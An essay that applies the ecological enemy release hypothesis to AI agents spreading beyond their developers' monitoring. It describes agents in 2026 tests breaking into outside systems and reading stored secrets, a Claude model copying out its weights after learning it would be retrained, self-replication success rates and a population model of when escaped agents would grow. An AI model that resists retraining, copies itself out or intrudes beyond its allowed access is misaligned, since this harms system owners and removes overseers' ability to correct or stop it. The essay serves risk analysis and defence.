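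Staff also took about five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents took control of the machine hosting the software server and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

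Other cases from 2026 took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but this became known only in August, at least six weeks later. In one case, from a set of 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a software maintainer became suspicious and rejected an agent's malicious code.

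In all these incidents, the agents were running on computers that the developers or testers controlled. The July agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, but the models producing those commands ran on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its own tests. The detection times therefore show how quickly people noticed agents that somebody could still switch off. They don't show how long an agent would last without an owner who could do that.

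### Can agents copy themselves?

To last outside a monitored data centre, a group of agents would have to replace those that defenders remove. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can set up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a new computer. Air and colleagues report that the success rate in these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously, but whether a model tends to do so depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which an older Claude model copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

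In tests published in May 2026, Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working model there. This table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
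| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight model. Their figures are therefore evidence about the second route out of oversight, not about whether a company's secret weights could escape. Both companies have since released newer models, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

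The last column shows the effect of refusals, the only limit in the earlier table that still applies when a model's weights are copied elsewhere. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. But refusal is a weak barrier, because the open-weight models often went ahead when the researchers described the same task differently, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by further training.

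In a longer test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the start. But the larger open-weight model succeeded in only 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, and much more often if it could retry.

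The tests also left out most of the obstacles an agent would face outside a monitored data centre. Each computer had one easy weakness and none of the layers of protection that real systems have, and the researchers told the agents which computer to attack. Few computers on the internet have the hardware to run these models. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty would probably be finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable.

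Crawley and Tanaka's model shows why that search matters so much. For agents working separately, the population changes in each round of attempts by

*κ* × *q* − *μ* per agent

where *q* is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, *κ* is the number of new agents that each success adds, and *μ* is the *loss rate*, the share of existing agents lost during the round. If *q* is 33% and each success adds one agent, the population grows only when it loses less than 33% of its members per round.

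In the tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for companies' median time to detect an intruder. If defenders removed half the agents every ten days, the loss rate would be about 0.3% per hour, and a population that copied itself hourly would grow rapidly. But if each agent needed a month to find a suitable computer, defenders would remove 87.5% of the agents in each round and the population would die out. With these numbers, it would shrink if each attempt took more than about six days. Air and colleagues didn't test how long the search would take, so their success rates don't establish which outcome is more likely.

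The agents in the July incident shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and agents that pool their work may succeed more often as their number grows. Suppose a group of 100 agents succeeds in 20% of rounds and a group of 1,000 in 40%, that each success doubles the group, and that the loss rate is 30%. The smaller group shrinks by a tenth per round on average, and the larger one grows by a tenth, although no single agent has become more capable. Ecologists say that a population has a *strong Allee effect* when it declines below a certain size and grows above it. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on a few agents can't establish that a large number would stay contained.

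They call their theory a toy model, and two of its simplifying assumptions favour growth. It assumes that suitable computers don't run out, and that agents in a large group are no more likely to be caught than agents in a small one. At OpenAI, heavy activity by the agents crashed the software server on 4 July, and staff discovered while restoring it that the agents had taken it over.

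## Would AI agents beyond monitoring meet defences adapted to them?

An AI agent running outside its developer's data centre would meet passwords, payment checks and security staff, but hardly any defence that somebody designed with AI agents in mind. In this respect it resembles a plant in a country without its specialist beetles. But a plant can lose its beetles without becoming more common, so the resemblance means little unless the rest of the argument carries over. Rewritten for AI agents, the five claims are:

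1. The developer's defences hold agents down inside the data centre.
2. Agents leave those defences behind when they get out.
3. Defences outside don't replace them, so agents have a lower loss rate than they had inside and than other intruders have.
4. A lower loss rate lets the number of agents grow.
5. This explains why some agents spread and others don't.

The evidence supports claim 2 for some agents and partly supports claim 3. Claims 1 and 4 are doubtful, and there is no evidence yet on claim 5.

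### Comparisons with invasive species

Several writers compare AI with invasive species, mostly for reasons other than a lack of natural enemies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this comparison rather than one with predators and prey because companies design AI systems to do what people do, so AI and people would compete for the same niche. A TechRadar news report, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, bases the comparison on how evolving AI systems might adapt.

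Joelle Jenny came closer to claim 3 in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018). She imagined simple programs that copy themselves and settle where people can't remove them. She attributed the danger partly to the internet's builders having treated security as an afterthought, so her weeds spread because general defences are poor everywhere.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes something much like enemy loss in agents that run on a blockchain, a record that thousands of computers keep jointly and that no single operator can switch off. Such an agent pays for its computing from its own digital wallet. If its owner dies or loses the key, nobody monitors or corrects the agent any more, although it hasn't moved. Hu and Fangting call it *feral*, like a farm animal that has gone wild. The work is speculative and centres on a fictional technical standard dated 2035,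 but it starts from a real system, Spore.fun, which has run since 2024. Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and start successor agents.

### Do a developer's defences limit its agents?

Inside a data centre, the number of agents depends mainly on how many the company chooses to run. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents in a test, and its monitors lead staff to stop 50 of them a day. If the company replaces those 50 each day, it has 1,000 agents with or without monitors. Like the plants on the molehills, the agents fill a fixed number of places. If claim 1 means that monitors keep down the number of agents, it is probably false.

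Monitors can still limit what agents do, but the evidence for this is thin and comes from the developers. The July break-in shows only what agents did while nobody was monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI's early experiments with the instructions and harness from its commercial products are closer to the ecologists' exclusion experiments, because they compared the same models in different settings. But anyone who runs a model elsewhere can leave out the instructions and harness.

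Whether an agent leaves the defences behind (claim 2) depends on how it gets out. An agent that uses a stolen API key is still subject to the company's filters, much as a plant shipped in a pot still carries its soil fungi. An agent running on copied weights escapes the monitors but keeps the model's refusals until somebody trains them away. The comparison fits open-weight models less well, because the developer never monitored them on other people's computers, so an agent built on one has no monitors to escape.

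### How strong are the defences outside?

Claim 3 involves two comparisons, as it does in ecology. The first compares an agent outside monitoring with the same agent under monitoring. The second compares the unmonitored agent with other intruders in its new surroundings, such as human criminals and ordinary malicious software.

Several detection times suggest that agents beyond a developer's monitoring meet less resistance than the developer could put up. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal took at least six weeks to become known. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), a blog post by ChatGPT Is Eating the World that repeats a CNBC report, describes how OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The public heard of it in September, and OpenAI had learned of it only some weeks earlier. OpenAI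 estimates that its current monitors would have caught the July agents before they broke in.

Even when people notice an attack, they may not realise that AI agents are behind it. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The organisers scripted that delay, so it isn't evidence of how long identification would take. But *Infinite Potential*, RAND's summary of the exercise, reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded.

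General defences, however, work from an agent's first day outside monitoring. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the main obstacles to agents that copy themselves as identity checks, realistic security measures and the difficulty of setting up copies that keep running. None of these depends on knowing that the intruder is an AI. Agents have since become much better at setting up copies, but only on computers with easily exploited weaknesses and no layers of protection.

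Detection times give no sign that agents have an advantage over other intruders. Hugging Face detected the July agents in less than half the time that companies typically take to detect an intruder. But this is a single case, and such busy agents may have been easier to notice than a careful intruder. Detection times also leave out intruders that nobody detected, so if some agents have gone unnoticed, the known cases make the defences look better than they are.

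The philosopher Maarten Boudry points to computer viruses and worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and have been around since the 1980s. They have billions of machines to attack, and some change their form to avoid detection, yet they haven't taken over the internet, because a whole industry works against them. An agent that escaped notice would face the same industry. This is good evidence that general defences can contain software that spreads by itself, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a conventional worm carries its methods with it, while an agent can look for new ones. In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran from Canada to India, the agents had to find a different type of weakness on each computer.

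Agents beyond monitoring may also meet enemies they rarely faced before. In a *prompt injection* attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page or message so that an AI system reads and follows them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares such attacks to predators but describes the parallel as suggestive, not predictive. An agent that roams the internet reads far more text from strangers than one in a closed test, and criminals could use such text to take the agent over. This resembles the increased susceptibility hypothesis, in which a newcomer has fewer kinds of enemy but suffers more from them.

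### Additions, losses and a critical number of agents

Claim 4 is about population size, which Crawley and Tanaka model most explicitly. They count an AI system as a member of the population if it is running and can help add others. Copying a model's weights to a disk therefore doesn't increase the population, but recruiting an AI system that is already running does.

For agents working separately, growth per round is κ × *q* − μ, where μ is the loss rate. Agents that cooperate make one joint attempt per round, so their growth is κ × *p* − μ, where *p* is the group's chance of success and κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one. The population grows when *p* is greater than μ ÷ κ.

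The model treats a break-in as a search through branching sequences of steps. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so it takes several times as much work as the step before. Crawley and Tanaka assume that searching one step deeper always solves the same share of the cases that are still unsolved. A larger group can do more work, so it succeeds more often, but the improvement is slow:

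*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N* ÷ *N*₀)^−β

Here *N* is the size of the group and *p*₀ is the success rate measured in a test with *N*₀ agents. The *collaboration gain*, β, sets how fast the failure rate falls as the group grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures, so 32 agents succeed 12.2% of the time and 64 agents 14.3%.

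Setting *p*(*N*) equal to the ratio of losses to additions gives the critical population size:

*N*crit = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

With a ratio of 0.20, this is 16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, although a population of 500 of the same agents would grow. The table shows the results for other ratios.

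| Ratio of losses to additions | Critical number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.25 | about 2,900 |
| 0.30 | about 21,000 |

Enemy release would appear in this model as a lower ratio. Suppose that a success doubles the group (κ = 1), and that agents lose 20% of their number per round where defences are good and 15% where they are weaker. A group of 200 agents would shrink by 2.4% per round against the good defences and grow by 2.6% against the weaker ones. The loss rate is only a quarter lower, but that is enough to bring the critical size below 200. Defenders can also use this sensitivity, since raising the ratio from 0.20 to 0.25 would make the critical size more than six times as large.

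This is a toy model, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that present agents are near any threshold. The exponent 1/β is about 29, so a small error in a measured rate becomes a large error in the result. To check their formula, they fitted it to OpenAI's published results for one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and found β between 0.025 and 0.069 depending on the model's settings. With the other numbers unchanged, that range puts the critical size between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Results for three group sizes can't show how larger groups would do, and the test didn't involve adding agents. Yet OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than in the published security tests.

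Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about cooperation. If agents partly duplicate each other's work, the critical number in their example rises from 463 to 1,714. If a shared communication channel limits the group, the critical number is about 550, but no group of any size can grow when β is below about 0.026. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow.

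The assumption of a constant loss rate matters most for the comparison with enemies, which regulate a population most reliably when their effect gets stronger as the population gets denser. Suppose the loss rate instead starts at 15% and rises by one percentage point for every 100 agents, because larger groups attract more attention. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, where each success doubles the group, the critical size then rises from 82 to about 125, and the population stops growing at about 545 rather than growing without end. Nobody has measured whether real defences respond in this way.

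### Would hardware, money or access run out first?

The model also sets no limit on the number of suitable computers. Suppose that each agent needs its own machine and that only 300 machines are both powerful enough and open to attack. At a ratio of 0.20, the agents could never reach the critical number of 463. At 0.15, a group of more than 82 would grow until it filled all 300 machines. Lowering the loss rate further would then add no agents, just as extra seeds added no plants to the full meadow. Weak defences could therefore allow a population to take off, but the supply of machines would limit its size.

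Hardware may also prevent the take-off of the largest models. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that training, storing and running a current large model takes so much computing that its covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Smaller models are harder to notice. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the open-weight model that copied itself across four countries needed only one data-centre graphics processor per copy. In some runs, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first computer, so the websites that distribute models could be another place to stop them.

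An agent that rents its machines needs an income, and Hu and Fangting report that a study of Spore.fun's agents documented both extinctions and survival under market pressure. They expect that where nobody can switch an agent off, control will shift to the services it deals with. Websites would stop listing it, companies that issue digital currencies would freeze its money, and other services would refuse it. The agent would then struggle to pay for its machines, and nobody would have to find them.

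On present evidence, a lower loss rate alone probably wouldn't let agents multiply, because they would also need vulnerable, powerful machines or a steady income. But these limits are loosening as smaller models become more capable.

Claim 5 faces the same objection as the enemy release hypothesis in ecology, where harmless introduced species lose enemies too. Open-weight models on private computers run beyond the developer's monitoring, and most of them presumably do nothing worse than answer questions. The absence of monitors can't explain why one of them would spread and the others wouldn't. Its abilities, its instructions and the person who launched it are likelier reasons. Ecologists can compare invaders with harmless newcomers, but the same comparison can't be made for AI agents, because none of the 2026 incidents involved a population of agents that replaced its own losses on other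 people's computers.

### Would a gap last?

Introduced plants in Europe took roughly two to three centuries to gain as many enemies as the natives around them, but people can design a new defence against AI agents in days and copy it at almost no cost. If one company works out how to recognise a particular kind of agent and sends the rule to 10,000 others, and half of them install it within a week, the agents then face a new enemy on 5,000 networks. In that time, a fungus that had adapted to a new host would still be spreading from field to field. Defenders also have real cases to learn from. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026 that their models had got into outside systems.

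This speed is the strongest reason to doubt that agents would have a long release. But defenders can share only what somebody has noticed and is willing to reveal, and OpenAI kept the German case to itself for weeks. Vulnerable computers also disproportionately belong to owners who are slow to install defences, so the 5,000 companies that ignored the new rule would matter more to the agents than the 5,000 that used it.

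Sharing a developer's detection methods resembles classical biological control. The developer has studied its own models and may know habits that no outsider would recognise. However, monitors that read a model's reasoning wouldn't help outside defenders, who can't see that reasoning. Developers could share signs that are visible from outside, such as an agent's typical sequences of commands or the way it stores stolen passwords.

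As with insects, narrow and broad methods both have drawbacks. A rule tuned to one company's models would miss other companies' models, while a broad rule would also stop harmless users, as when commercial models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's own investigators. A bad rule is at least easier to undo than the release of a moth, because a company can delete it. But publishing a detection method may help people or agents who want to avoid it.

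The closest parallel to releasing a living enemy is a proposal that Vermeer examines in a RAND paper on how people could respond to a rogue AI that had spread around the world. They could build specialised AI tools to act against it, called, for example, "digital vermin" or "hunter/killer AI". Vermeer considers these tools more targeted than disrupting the internet, but speculative. They might escape control themselves, and they might not work against a sophisticated opponent. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable in such an emergency. This conclusion is about the worst case and doesn't apply to a few agents on a few hacked machines.

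General protection of likely targets would avoid these risks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, points out that stopping an AI when it tries to do harm would also work against open models, which no developer can contain.

### Could the agents adapt too?

Cheatgrass can respond to a new fungus only by evolving over generations. AI agents might respond much faster, but they could evolve only under certain conditions. Natural selection can't act on exact copies of a model, because they don't differ. Hintze tested whether language models could reproduce with variation by having very small ones write the programs that trained their offspring. In one line of three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the other 17 was fatal. Mutations survived only when the team added text that had no function. Hintze considers it technically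 and economically infeasible, for now, for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

Selection doesn't need mutations if the agents already differ, for instance because they run on different models or follow different instructions. Suppose that each agent adds an average of 0.18 new agents per round, that defenders remove 20% of ordinary agents but only 15% of a cautious type each round, and that one agent in 100 is cautious at the start. The cautious type becomes the majority after about 92 rounds, which is about four days if a round lasts an hour and 21 months if it lasts a week. Grey and Segerie expect this kind of selection, in which copies that evade detection replace those that don't. Defenders could write many new rules in that time, unless they fail to see the cautious agents.

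Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think the danger is close enough to justify immediate regulation. They concede that current systems didn't evolve their ability to copy themselves, but argue that this ability makes possible an "ecosystem scenario" in which AI evolves without human control. In the opposite "breeder" scenario, people choose which systems to develop further. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with going feral and the second with domestication, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) puts the feral scenario further off than Müller and colleagues do. They disagree less about the danger itself. *The Selfish Machine*, also sceptical of the evolutionary argument, accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,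 respond that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell one scenario from the other. Crawley and Tanaka similarly propose that companies enlarge groups of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how their success and loss rates change.

AI developers, who act as the breeders here, are a more immediate problem for defences than evolution among the agents. Claude models became far better at the copying tests within nine months because Anthropic trained new ones, not because any agent evolved. A detection rule that relies on one model's habits may fail against its successor, and defenders would have to learn the new habits each time. Cancelling a password or refusing a payment stops either model, whatever its habits.
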